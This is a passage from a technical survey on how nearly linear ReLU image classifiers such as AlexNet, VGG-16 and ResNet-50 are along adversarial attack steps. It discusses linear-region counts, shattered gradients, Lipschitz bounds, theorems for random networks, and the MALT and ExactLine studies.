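Call each ReLU at one position and in one channel of a layer a unit. Let $z(x)$ be the number the unit receives and $b_z$ its threshold, so that the unit is on when $z(x)$ exceeds $b_z$. Inside a linear region $z$ is itself a linear function of the pixels, with gradient $\nabla z(x)$. To bring $z$ to its threshold, the image has to move by at least $|z(x)-b_z|$ divided by the length of that gradient. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, obtain the distance to the nearest boundary by taking the smallest such value over all units:

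$$\text{distance}(x)=\min_{z}\frac{|z(x)-b_z|}{|\nabla z(x)|}.$$

A unit that is 0.3 above its threshold and has a gradient of length 2 would switch off after the image moves 0.3/2 = 0.15 in the right direction. This estimate may be wrong for more distant units, because other units can switch first and change $\nabla z$. The smallest estimate across all units is still correct, because no unit switches before the image has moved that far. If the attack limits the change to each pixel instead of the Euclidean distance, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

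Max-pooling adds a similar condition. If $u_p$ is the largest input to a window, it stays the winner as long as $u_p\ge u_i$ for every other input $i$, which is the inequality that Croce and colleagues use to describe the region. The distance to the nearest change of winner is

$$\min_{i\neq p}\frac{u_p(x)-u_i(x)}{|\nabla u_p(x)-\nabla u_i(x)|}.$$

The gradients affect which of two inputs is larger only through their difference. Two almost equal inputs may never swap order if they rise and fall together, but a short move can swap them if their gradients are opposite.

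Affine layers, such as convolutions, add no conditions. The remaining conditions are linear inequalities in the pixel values, so each region is convex and a straight step can enter and leave it only once. The step can still cross the boundary of a single deeper unit several times, because that boundary bends wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier unit. The boundary of a first-layer unit is flat across the whole image space.

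In the worst case, this bending produces an enormous number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick reproduce a known construction in which $3n+4$ ReLUs and a single input form a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth. The slope changes sign from one tooth to the next, so it would be useless to an attack with steps longer than a tooth. But when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and thresholds, most of this structure disappeared, which suggests that ordinary networks are unlikely to contain anything like it.

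### Hanin and Rolnick's rule

They proved that the number is much lower for randomly initialized networks. The average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units multiplied by the segment's length, and the average distance from a point to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units. This is because, with random weights, a unit's input seldom crosses its threshold repeatedly as the image moves along a line. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of kinks, whatever its depth in the network.

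The proof doesn't cover training, so they tested its result on fully connected networks trained to classify MNIST's handwritten digits, with test accuracies of 95 to 98%. They counted regions exactly along lines through the origin and a random training image. The count was close to the number of units at initialization, fell slightly early in training, and then recovered. The average distance to the nearest boundary, measured over 10,000 points, stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training, where n is the number of units. Individual distances in one network varied over many orders of magnitude.

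The distance is the more useful of these two measurements for attacks. The thresholds in these networks started with a standard deviation of only 0.001, so at initialization, multiplying an image by a positive number leaves nearly all units in the same state. Almost every kink on a line through the origin must then lie close to the all-black image, so the number of kinks on the whole line is a poor guide to how densely they lie around an actual picture.

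Tiwari and Konidaris (2022), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, object that the theorem on distances assumes inputs spread evenly through a full-dimensional volume, whereas real images occupy a thin, curved subset of the space of all pixel values. They derive corresponding bounds for distances within such a subset, with constants that depend on its shape. The objection matters less for attacks than for studying what networks can learn, because an adversarial change doesn't have to keep the picture within the set of natural images. The distance in the full pixel space is therefore the right one for attacks. Hanin and Rolnick also repeated their measurement at real training and test images and found similar values.

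### What the rule would imply for the three networks

A convolutional layer has one ReLU for each position and channel. The first layer of VGG-16, the version of VGG with 16 layers of trainable weights, has 64 channels on a grid of 224 by 224, so it has 3.2 million ReLUs. The table below gives the total for all layers of each network, counted the same way. The other columns show the results of applying Hanin and Rolnick's rule to these totals, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

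| Network | ReLU units | Distance to nearest boundary | Boundaries per step of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 658,272 | 0.6 to 2.3 millionths | 700 to 2,600 |
| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 0.03 to 0.11 millionths | 14,000 to 53,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 9,081,856 | 0.04 to 0.17 millionths | 9,500 to 36,000 |

(The ResNet-50 figure is for the original design. A common later version halves the resolution one convolution later in some blocks and has about 9.6 million.)

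These distances are extrapolated from much smaller networks. One of those that Hanin and Rolnick examined has three hidden layers of 64 units, or 192 units, and VGG-16 has about 70,000 times as many. The smaller network is also fully connected and has no max-pooling. But if the rule holds even roughly, the nearest boundary to an image in VGG-16 is about as far away as the rounding error of a single pixel (neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 differ by 0.06 millionths).

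The last column needs one more assumption, because an attack step doesn't move straight toward the nearest boundary. A step that moves every pixel by $\alpha$ with random signs changes the input of a unit by about $0.8\,\alpha\,|\nabla z|$ on average, so it can reach boundaries up to about $0.8\alpha$ away. If the nearest of $N$ boundaries is typically $c/N$ away, and the others are spread evenly near the image, about $0.8\alpha N/c$ of them lie within that range. The step moves toward half of these and away from the rest, so it crosses about $0.4\,\alpha N/c$ boundaries. The ranges in the table come from setting $c$ to 1.5 and to 0.4.

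Real attack steps probably switch more ReLUs than the formula predicts. For a step of 8/255, the formula predicts that between 0.8% and 3.1% will switch, but an FGSM step of that size switched 7.73% of the ReLUs in the small colour-image classifier mentioned earlier.

To stay within one region, an attack would thus need steps of about a thousandth of a brightness level on AlexNet, and about a twentieth of that on VGG-16. The basic iterative method works with steps of a whole level, so its success must depend on the gradients in the regions it crosses being similar enough to the one it last computed, rather than on the network being exactly linear over each step.

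### Many boundaries, small jumps

The number of regions is a poor guide to how much the gradients in them differ. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, showed this in an 8-layer VGG and an 18-layer ResNet trained on the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They shifted each of 1,024 training images around a small circle and joined the shifted copies by straight lines. An algorithm found each boundary along these lines by calculating where the next unit would switch, stepping just past that point and calculating again. They also measured how far the logits on each line departed from a linear change between their values at its two ends.

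The two measurements were at most weakly correlated across paths, with a rank correlation between −0.15 and 0.27 in every setting. Training without data augmentation (adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images) made the logits less straight on at least 98% of paths on CIFAR-10. The number of regions rose on about two thirds of the paths for VGG but on only 3% for ResNet, so the ResNet became more nonlinear while its paths crossed fewer boundaries.

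They also trained the ResNet at increasing widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. The number of regions in the image space grew with every increase in width. The departure from straightness rose only until the network was just large enough to fit all the training labels, and then fell. Beyond that size, neighbouring regions became more alike even as their number grew.

One explanation is that adding units makes each jump in the slope smaller. Kubo, Banno and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, measured the slope of the output along straight lines between pairs of images. They tested fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets, before and during training. They found that the number of jumps along a line was at most about half the number of hidden units in the network. Each jump was small and apparently random in size, like a step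 in a random walk.

In an untrained network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and $d$ input values, a line has about $m/2$ kinks, and the jump at each kink has a standard deviation of about $2/\sqrt{md}$. A random walk with a fixed end value strays furthest at the midpoint, by half the standard deviation of a jump times the square root of the number of jumps. This gives $1/\sqrt{2d}$ (Kubo and colleagues print $1/\sqrt d$, which seems to be a slip). The result does not depend on the width $m$, because doubling the number of units doubles the number of kinks but shrinks the jumps enough to compensate.

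In the previous section's formula, each jump $J_j$ at time $t_j$ during an attack step adds $J_j(1-t_j)$ to the output. Suppose a step crosses $K$ evenly spaced kinks with jumps of typical size $\sigma$. The total error is about $\sigma K/2$ if all the jumps raise the output, but only about $\sigma\sqrt{K/3}$ if their signs are random. With 1,000 kinks, these errors are about $500\sigma$ and $18\sigma$.

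Random jumps also reduce what an attacker gains from smaller steps. A step one tenth as long crosses a tenth as many kinks, and at each kink the slope along the step jumps by a tenth as much. The error then shrinks by a factor of about 32 and the predicted fall by a factor of 10, so the relative error shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, compared with 10 in the smooth case.

The jumps in slope may be less random in a real attack. An attack picks the direction in which the slope at the starting image is lowest. Slopes further along are likely to be less extreme, so the jumps probably raise the slope on average. Both studies used lines between natural images or shifted copies of them, which were not selected for their slope at the start.

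Kubo and colleagues' conclusion that the output is "almost linear" between images also needs care. They scaled each output vector to length 1 and reported that its slope differed from a straight line's by much less than 1. But two such outputs can't differ by more than 2, and the images are many units apart, so the slopes themselves would be well below 1 in any case. Two other findings support the conclusion better. In a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, the 1,000 outputs looked nearly straight along the line plotted between two images. And as their smaller networks trained, the difference between the output at the midpoint and the average of the outputs at the two ends became smaller than the correct class's lead.

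### Shattered gradients in untrained networks

A better-known analysis appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how strongly the gradients at two different inputs correlate in a network with random weights. In a plain network the correlation halves with every layer, so if the network is deep enough, the gradients at different inputs are almost uncorrelated.

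The proof works by counting paths through the network. A path runs from the input to the output through one unit in each layer, and it is active if every ReLU on it is on. The gradient is the sum, over all active paths, of the product of the weights on each path. Because the weights are independent and average zero, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so the covariance of the gradients at two inputs depends only on the paths that are active for both.

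Let there be $L$ layers of $N$ units ($L$ is a number of layers here, not the smoothness constant of the previous section). Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if each unit tossed a coin. Then $(N/2)^L$ paths are active for one input and $(N/4)^L$ for both. The usual initialization gives the product of weights on a path a variance of $(2/N)^L$. The variance of the gradient is therefore 1, while the covariance, and with it the correlation, is

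$$\Big(\frac N4\Big)^L\Big(\frac 2N\Big)^L=\frac1{2^L}.$$

A skip connection gives the signal a second path through each layer, one that is open for every input. The path through the ReLUs contributes 1 to the variance and 1/2 to the covariance, and the skip connection contributes 1 to both. After $L$ layers the variance is $2^L$ and the covariance is $(3/2)^L$, so the correlation is $(3/4)^L$, which still shrinks exponentially but more slowly than without skip connections.

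The large improvement comes from combining skip connections with batch normalization. The signal on the skip path grows from layer to layer, but normalization rescales the input to each block, so later blocks add relatively less to the total. If the network also multiplies each block's output by a constant $\beta$ before adding it, the correlation falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt L)$ for very deep networks, where $L$ is the number of layers. At moderate depths, $1/\sqrt{1+\beta^2(L-1)}$ is closer to Balduzzi and colleagues' exact product. For 100 layers, the second formula gives 0.7 with $\beta=0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta=1$, which are the values they report. A plain network of that depth has a correlation indistinguishable from zero.

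The gradient of a deep plain network may still be useful to an attack. The weights in this analysis are random, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering, though they leave that question open. The analysis also compares inputs that are as different as two unrelated pictures, whereas an attack changes an image only slightly, which leaves most units in the same state.

By the same counting, if a step turns off a fraction $s$ of the active units in each of $L$ layers, the correlation between the gradients before and after it is $(1-s)^L$. VGG-16 has 15 layers of ReLUs, so the correlation would be 0.86 with $s$ at 1%, and about 0.3 with the 7.73% from the colour-picture classifier. For AlexNet, with 7 layers, it would be 0.93 and 0.57. These figures assume random weights and are not measurements, but they illustrate how the effect of a small rate of switching grows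 with depth.

A step can still lower the output when the correlation is only 0.3. Suppose each new slope equals 0.3 times the old one plus an independent random part. The random parts largely cancel over 150,528 pixel values, so at the end of the step the output is still falling, at about 0.3 times the initial rate. In this model, a loss of correlation makes the step less effective than expected from the initial gradient but doesn't reverse its effect. The slopes of neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the random parts cancel less completely in practice. For a step to raise the output, though, the gradients further along generally have to oppose the first one, as they do beyond the bottom of a valley.

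One of their experiments did compare gradients at nearby inputs. They gave networks a single input number and 200 ReLUs per layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced points from −2 to 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, even though neighbouring points were only 0.016 apart. This is a harsh test, because thousands of units all have their kinks along one line, whereas an image classifier spreads its boundaries over 150,528 dimensions. Still, it shows that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee similar gradients at nearby inputs.

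### Pooling, depth, normalization and skip connections

The three architectures differ in almost every respect that matters here, and not all the differences favour the same network.

VGG-16 uses max-pooling the most, with 1.5 million windows of four inputs each. AlexNet has about 122,000 windows and ResNet-50 about 201,000, each with nine inputs. Comparing these numbers with the ReLU totals understates the importance of pooling. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* reports that a search of small networks for kinks that affected the output found changes of pooling winner far more often than ReLU switches. However, a network with little pooling hides fewer of its ReLU kinks, so replacing max-pooling with another operation may not make the gradient steadier.

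AlexNet has the advantage of being shallower. A signal passes through only 7 layers of ReLUs, compared with 15 in VGG-16 and up to 49 in ResNet-50. ResNet-50's skip connections shorten many of these paths, but even the shortest includes 17 ReLUs, because the original design applies one after the first convolution and one after each of its 16 additions. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed a simpler block with no ReLU on the skip path. Their approximation gives a correlation of about a quarter for 16 such blocks with $\beta=1$, against 0.00003 for a plain network as deep as VGG-16. The real ResNet-50 presumably lies in between.

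Batch normalization also affects how quickly the gradient changes. Balduzzi and colleagues observed that without it, many units deep in an untrained plain network are on for all inputs or off for all inputs. These units never switch, so they add no kinks. With batch normalization, most units are on for about half the inputs, which makes better use of the ReLUs but makes the gradients shatter faster. The figure of $1/2^L$ assumes that balance, so it probably exaggerates the shattering in the original AlexNet and VGG, which have no batch normalization. It should be more accurate for later versions of VGG with batch normalization. The original AlexNet also uses local response normalization, which changes the gradient by bending the output slightly even where no unit switches.

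On these grounds, ResNet's gradient should persist better than its depth suggests, and VGG-16 has the most opportunities for error because it has the most units and the most pooling. This ranking is based only on the networks' designs. The size of every jump also depends on the weights, which training changes, and neither Gamba and colleagues nor Kubo and colleagues compared trained networks of the three families over the length of an attack step.

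### What a Lipschitz bound leaves out

A Lipschitz constant, the usual choice for summarizing a network in one number, can't replace this comparison. It is a number $M$ such that the output never changes by more than $M$ times the distance the image moves. Papers on robustness often report one, and a small value guarantees that small changes to the image have small effects. But it only limits how steep the function is, and an attacker who wants to trust the gradient needs to know how fast the steepness changes.

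The Lipschitz constant $M$ does not determine how quickly the gradient changes. The function $1000u$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, but its gradient predicts it exactly over any distance. The earlier example $\sin(100u)/100$ has a constant of only 1, but its slope reverses within a distance of 0.0314. $M$ only limits the length of the gradient, so two gradients can differ by at most $2M$, and the error of the first-order prediction is at most $2M$ times the length of the step. This bound shrinks in proportion to the step, as the predicted fall does, so it gives no reason to think that shorter steps are more reliable.

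The available bounds are also very loose. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the five convolutional layers of a trained AlexNet without local response normalization. They calculated how much each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and multiplied the results to get a bound of 2,510. For GoogLeNet, a deeper network, the same method gave nearly ten trillion. Multiplying assumes that the difference each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, and that no ReLU or pooling window discards any of it.

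Linearizing AlexNet at 500 photographs instead gave a largest stretch of 1.44. Across a million random pairs of photographs, the outputs never differed by more than 0.00732 times the distance between the photographs.

The last two values differ by a factor of about 200, and this gap is more informative about the gradient than the bound is. Zou and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the direction of greatest change, which varies considerably between photographs. They also found that when they moved images along that direction, longer moves changed the output less per unit of distance, so the local linear description overstated the effect of larger moves. A direction calculated once at the clean image could still be useful for some distance. On 50 test images, AlexNet gave a wrong answer after a move along that direction that averaged roughly two or three brightness levels per pixel.

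## How nearly linear networks are over the length of an attack

A single attack step on AlexNet or VGG-16 probably crosses hundreds or thousands of kinks, so neither network is exactly linear over that distance. Both may still be linear enough for the gradient to be a good guide. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this idea. Several theorems support it for networks with random weights, but the evidence from trained networks is more mixed.

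### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity. For a linear score whose $n$ weights have average size $m$, the many small effects described earlier add up to $\epsilon mn$. This sum grows with $n$, so it can be large even when the change to each pixel, $\epsilon$, is below 1/255, the smallest brightness difference an ordinary image file can record.

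This arithmetic keeps $m$ fixed as $n$ grows. But the usual initialization gives the weights a variance of about $1/n$, so that signals don't grow with the number of inputs. Their average magnitude is then $0.8/\sqrt n$, and the score changes by $0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt n$, which still grows with the size of the image, but more slowly. For 150,528 pixel values and a budget of 8/255, the change is about 9.7, while the score itself is typically around 1 or less.

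Goodfellow and colleagues expected deep networks to behave similarly because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Examples include ReLU and the maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST digits, FGSM fooled a maxout network on 89.4% of images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A network of radial basis function units, which respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, misclassified 55.4% of its FGSM images, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%.

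These error rates are indirect evidence, because a network can misclassify the image at the end of the step without its output having changed by the predicted amount. Goodfellow and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction by plotting a maxout network's ten logits as they moved one digit along its FGSM direction. The curves were "conspicuously piecewise linear", and the network kept misclassifying the digit over a wide range of distances. However, the plot covers only one image, and a piecewise linear curve can still bend where its pieces meet.

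### One gradient step in a random network

Near-linearity has been proved for networks with independent Gaussian weights and a single output $f$, whose sign gives the predicted class. The input has $n$ values of typical size 1, so its Euclidean length is about $\sqrt n$. With the usual scaling of the weights, $f(x)$ is typically no larger than a constant, and the length of its gradient stays above a constant however large $n$ is.

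If $f$ were linear, a move of length $|f(x)|/|\nabla f(x)|$ along the gradient line would bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer one would change its sign. As $n$ grows, this move becomes smaller relative to the image, because the image's length grows and the move's does not. An image with 150,528 values has length 388, so a move of length 1 is 0.26% of it.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result of this kind. They assumed a fully connected ReLU network of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks, following the gradient in sufficiently small steps flips the answer within a distance of about $|x|/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof shows that the gradient does not become short anywhere near $x$. The proof still holds if the gradient changes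 direction, because the attack recomputes the gradient at each step.

A single step requires more, because the first gradient has to remain useful for the whole distance. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that it does in random networks with one hidden layer. The layer can be wider than the input, as long as its width grows more slowly than exponentially with $n$. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed depth, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others. The relative size of the perturbation is again a constant divided by $\sqrt n$, but here the constant grows exponentially with depth. The paper also proves that a random network can be so deep that its output is almost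 constant, and such a network has no adversarial examples.

Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the upper limit on width. Most recently, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the work to convolutional networks, proving that one gradient step of constant length flips the answer with probability at least 0.95. They assume a fixed depth, a number of channels that doesn't grow too much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. They conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too.

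### Why the gradient barely turns

A network with one hidden layer of $k$ ReLUs shows what keeps the gradient steady. Its output is

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^k a_j\operatorname{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x),$$

where each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and each $w_j$ is a random vector of length about 1. The input to a ReLU, $w_j\cdot x$, has a standard deviation of 1. A move of length $R$ at right angles to $x$, chosen without regard to the weights, changes that input by only about $R/\sqrt n$. Few ReLUs are close enough to zero to switch, and the expected fraction is about $s=R/(\pi\sqrt n)$.

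If the network is close to linear, $R=4$ is enough to flip nearly every input. With this $R$ and $n=150{,}528$, only a fraction $s=0.33\%$ of the ReLUs switch. Each switch adds or removes a vector of length $1/\sqrt k$ in the gradient. Because the signs are random, these $sk$ vectors mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about $\sqrt s$. The gradient has a length of about $\sqrt{1/2}$, so it changes by a fraction $\sqrt{2s}$, or 8%.

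The calculation is not a proof, because a real attack uses the weights to choose its direction. Bubeck and colleagues deal with this by bounding the change in the gradient for every move up to length $R$ at once. Montanari and Wu consider only the line along the gradient, which is enough for the attack.

With a smooth activation function, the same result follows from the Hessian. Up to logarithmic factors, Bubeck and colleagues estimate that its largest effect in any direction is about $1/\sqrt n$, so the smoothness constant $L$ in the earlier descent inequality is also about $1/\sqrt n$, and steps are safe up to lengths of order $\sqrt n$. An attack needs a length of only order 1.

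These results are about very large networks. For a common activation such as tanh and a 5% chance of failure, the constants in Bubeck and colleagues' proof would require billions of input values and billions of hidden units. Their experiments suggest that the effect appears in much smaller networks. In networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a single step flipped every sampled input once $n$ and $k$ exceeded 50. Success at $n = 50$ is weak evidence, because the longest step they allowed was about twice the length of the input. The better evidence is that the required step stayed about the same length as $n$ grew, and so shrank relative to the input. Deeper networks, with up to six hidden layers, needed larger $n$ and $k$ before every input flipped.

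The theorems are about plain gradient steps. Because Bubeck and colleagues' bound covers all directions, it should also apply to a sign step of the same Euclidean length. If the slopes follow a Gaussian distribution, the predicted change from the sign step is about 80% of that from a plain gradient step. Other proofs are harder to adapt. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022), which proves a related property of adversarial perturbations, notes that taking the sign destroys the Gaussian distribution its proof relies on.

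### Three scales, and where a pixel budget falls

Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales of distance around an image. At the macroscopic scale, moves are comparable to the length $\sqrt n$ of the image, and the function may be very complicated. At the mesoscopic scale, moves are much shorter than $\sqrt n$, and the function is almost linear. ReLU networks also have a microscopic scale, with moves much shorter than 1, where jumps in the gradient prevent any bound proportional to distance.

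Other researchers use the last term for even shorter moves, during which no ReLU switches and the network is exactly linear. By the earlier estimates, the first ReLU in AlexNet switches when the image has changed by about a millionth of the brightness range.

It is unclear whether the usual budgets fall within the mesoscopic scale. A move of length 1, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values that run from 0 to 1, changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness level. A budget of 8 levels allows a move about 12 times as long. The theorems guarantee near-linearity for moves whose length is a shrinking fraction of $\sqrt n$ as the image grows, but a budget of $\epsilon$ per value allows a Euclidean length of $\epsilon\sqrt n$, which is the same fraction of $\sqrt n$ at every image size.

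Training is a larger obstacle to applying these results. The theorems assume random weights drawn independently of a fixed image, whereas training adjusts the weights to the images and to one another. In the calculation above, the effects of the switched ReLUs cancel because their signs are random, but after training they may add up. A trained network also learns to separate its classes, so an attack may have to move the image further than in a random network, whose output is never far from zero. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training.

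The architectures also differ. Daniely and Mehalel's network has no max-pooling, and their limit on channel growth is hard to reconcile with VGG-16, which goes from 3 colour channels to 64 in its first layer.

Daniely and Schacham also trained fully connected networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell odd digits from even ones, and attacked 1,000 images with gradient descent. Most attacks succeeded within a few units of distance, on images of length 28. That distance agrees with the predicted order of magnitude, but it doesn't measure how steady the gradient was along the way.

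### MALT's evidence from robust networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, use near-linearity to decide which wrong class to aim for. If the image currently belongs to class $\ell$, their method estimates the distance to class $j$ as

$$\frac{F_\ell(x)-F_j(x)}{|\nabla F_\ell(x)-\nabla F_j(x)|}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is how much the gap can shrink per unit of distance. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier. A class that trails by 3 but gains 3 per unit is 1 unit away, so it is a better target than a class that trails by 2 and gains 1 per unit, which is 2 units away.

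MALT calculates these distances once, at the clean image, for the 100 classes with the highest logits. It then targets the nine closest classes with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks whose targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On nine networks trained to resist attacks, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on eight of those networks it succeeded on a few more. The largest gain on ImageNet was 0.06 percentage points, or three images out of 5,000.

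MALT was also about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet, but this is weak evidence of linearity because MALT needs at most 1,900 passes through the network per image, while AutoAttack needs up to 9,727, of which 5,000 belong to an attack that uses no gradients. The ranking of the targets is better evidence. On one network, more of the successful attacks reached MALT's first choice than the class with the highest remaining logit, so the gradients at the clean image helped to identify which class an attack could reach.

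Melamed and colleagues also measured the change in the gradient directly. They divided a move to the edge of the budget into 100 parts and at each point calculated

$$\frac{|\nabla F(x+v)-\nabla F(x)|}{|\nabla F(x)|},$$

where $v$ is the move so far. As long as this ratio stays below 1, a plain gradient step cannot be misleading, because a change shorter than the gradient itself cannot reverse the slope along the gradient's original direction. (A sign step has no such guarantee, since it gives steep and shallow slopes equal weight.)

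The ratio was very small along random directions and larger along the gradient, where small changes accumulated. Its average was nearly the same for an ImageNet network as for a CIFAR-100 network with about one fiftieth as many input values. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for mesoscopic near-linearity, which requires that the ratio not grow with image size. Under the theorems for random networks, the ratio should shrink as images get larger, but this comparison can't test that because the two networks had different architectures and different budgets.

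They also prove near-linearity for a trained network, under strong assumptions. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation, only that layer is trained, and all the training images lie in a flat subspace of pixel space. Training then never changes the components of the weights at right angles to the subspace, so these stay as random as they were at the start, and the earlier argument still applies in those directions. The theorem doesn't cover the learned part of the weights.

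### Cutting a line into its exact pieces

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) studied ordinarily trained networks and came to the opposite conclusion. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point on the line between two images where the network's linear formula changes.

The algorithm works through the network layer by layer. Along a straight line, the input to each ReLU in the first layer changes at a constant rate, say from $q$ to $r$. It crosses zero at the fraction $-q/(r-q)$ of the way, if that number lies between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs to two ReLUs go from −1 to 2 and from 4 to −2. The first ReLU switches on one third of the way along and the second switches off two thirds of the way along, which cuts the line into three pieces. The layer maps each piece to another straight line, so the algorithm can cut the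 pieces further at the next layer in the same way. For max-pooling, it cuts the line wherever a different input becomes the largest.

ExactLine often took a few seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On large ImageNet networks it took over an hour, mainly because of max-pooling, which none of the networks in the published experiments used.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to lines between images and their FGSM versions, and to lines from the images toward random changes of the same size. On MNIST networks with ordinary training, the FGSM line had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as the random line. This ratio ranged from 0.99 to 1.76 for the middle half of the images, so for about a quarter of all the images the FGSM line had no more pieces than the random one. On one picture of a bird, they counted about 213 pieces per unit along the FGSM line and 129 along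 a random one.

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the linear explanation is false, because it assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. Goodfellow and colleagues did not need such a strong assumption, and had described the logits as piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognize that a roughly constant gradient would be enough, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece of the line, weighting each piece by its length. The average difference was more than 250%. Crossing many boundaries would be compatible with the linear explanation if the gradient jumped only slightly at each one, but this result suggests that the jumps add up to a large change.

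Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance. The reduction was largest with DiffAI, a training method that calculates bounds on the network's output over a whole set of altered images. On the bird picture, a DiffAI network had 38 pieces per unit along a random direction. MALT's measurements all come from robust networks, so they may overstate how steady the gradient is in an ordinary AlexNet, VGG or ResNet.

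The more linear networks are harder to fool, but this doesn't contradict the explanation that linearity makes networks vulnerable. That explanation also needs the slopes to be steep enough for their sum to matter, and a network with small, constant slopes is both linear and robust. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces causes robustness or results from it.

### A wrong gradient can point the right way

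A 250% change in the gradient is well past the point at which a step is guaranteed to lower the output, but it doesn't imply that the step fails. Suppose the difference has 2.5 times the length of the starting gradient throughout an FGSM step on an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels. The outcome depends on the direction of the difference:

| Gradient along the step | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
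| 3.5 times the starting gradient | Falls 3.5 times as much as predicted |
| Starting gradient plus an unrelated part 2.5 times as long | Falls about as much as predicted, give or take 11% |
| −1.5 times the starting gradient | Rises by 1.5 times the predicted fall |

In the middle row, the unrelated part mostly cancels, as the random parts did in the earlier model of a partly correlated gradient. The starting gradient's slopes add up to about $0.8\sqrt n$ times its length, while the unrelated part contributes about its own length. The disturbance is therefore about $2.5/(0.8\sqrt n)$ of the prediction, or 11% for 784 pixels and 0.8% for 150,528 pixel values. Real differences may cancel less completely, but a comparison of whole gradients can still look much worse than the attack's actual progress.

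An attack also only needs to shrink the true class's lead enough to change the answer. If the true class leads by 3 and the gradient predicts that the lead will shrink by 10, the attack still succeeds when the lead shrinks by only 4, which is 60% less than predicted. In high dimensions the predicted change is often many times larger than the lead, so an attack can succeed even when the prediction is far off.

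Sotoudeh and Thakur's sample illustrates this. They chose FGSM images that the network classified differently from the originals, so every step had worked, even though the gradient changed by more than 250% on average. Because they left out the images on which FGSM failed, their figure doesn't measure how often a step is misleading. One gradient can often give a direction that fools the network, as Goodfellow and colleagues say, and still give a poor estimate of the slopes further along, as Sotoudeh and Thakur say.

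### How many gradients a path needs

If a single gradient is a poor estimate for a whole path, the next thing to know is how often an attack has to recompute it. Sotoudeh and Thakur's results on integrated gradients give a rough answer. This method, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), explains a network's output by dividing the credit for it among the pixels. It starts from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line to the actual image $x$. The credit for pixel $i$ is

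$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt .$$

The credits for all pixels sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, by the same identity that gave the true change over an attack step. In practice, users approximate the integral by evaluating the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points. If each gradient is used for the segment that follows its point, the approximate credits sum to exactly the change that first-order prediction gives for $m$ equal steps along the line, so using more points corresponds to taking smaller steps.

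ExactLine makes it possible to check the approximation, because the gradient is constant on each piece and the integral becomes a finite sum. Sotoudeh and Thakur did this for three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a black baseline:

| Network | Pieces on the path | Samples for an error within 5% | Error with the customary number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 25% |
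| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 24% |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 45% |

One gradient for every 19 pieces was enough in the small network, and one for every 52 in the large one. The steps only had to be short enough for the gradients along the way to average out. The path in the large network had more than five times as many pieces but needed only twice as many gradients, which also suggests that the number of pieces is a poor measure of how much the gradient changes.

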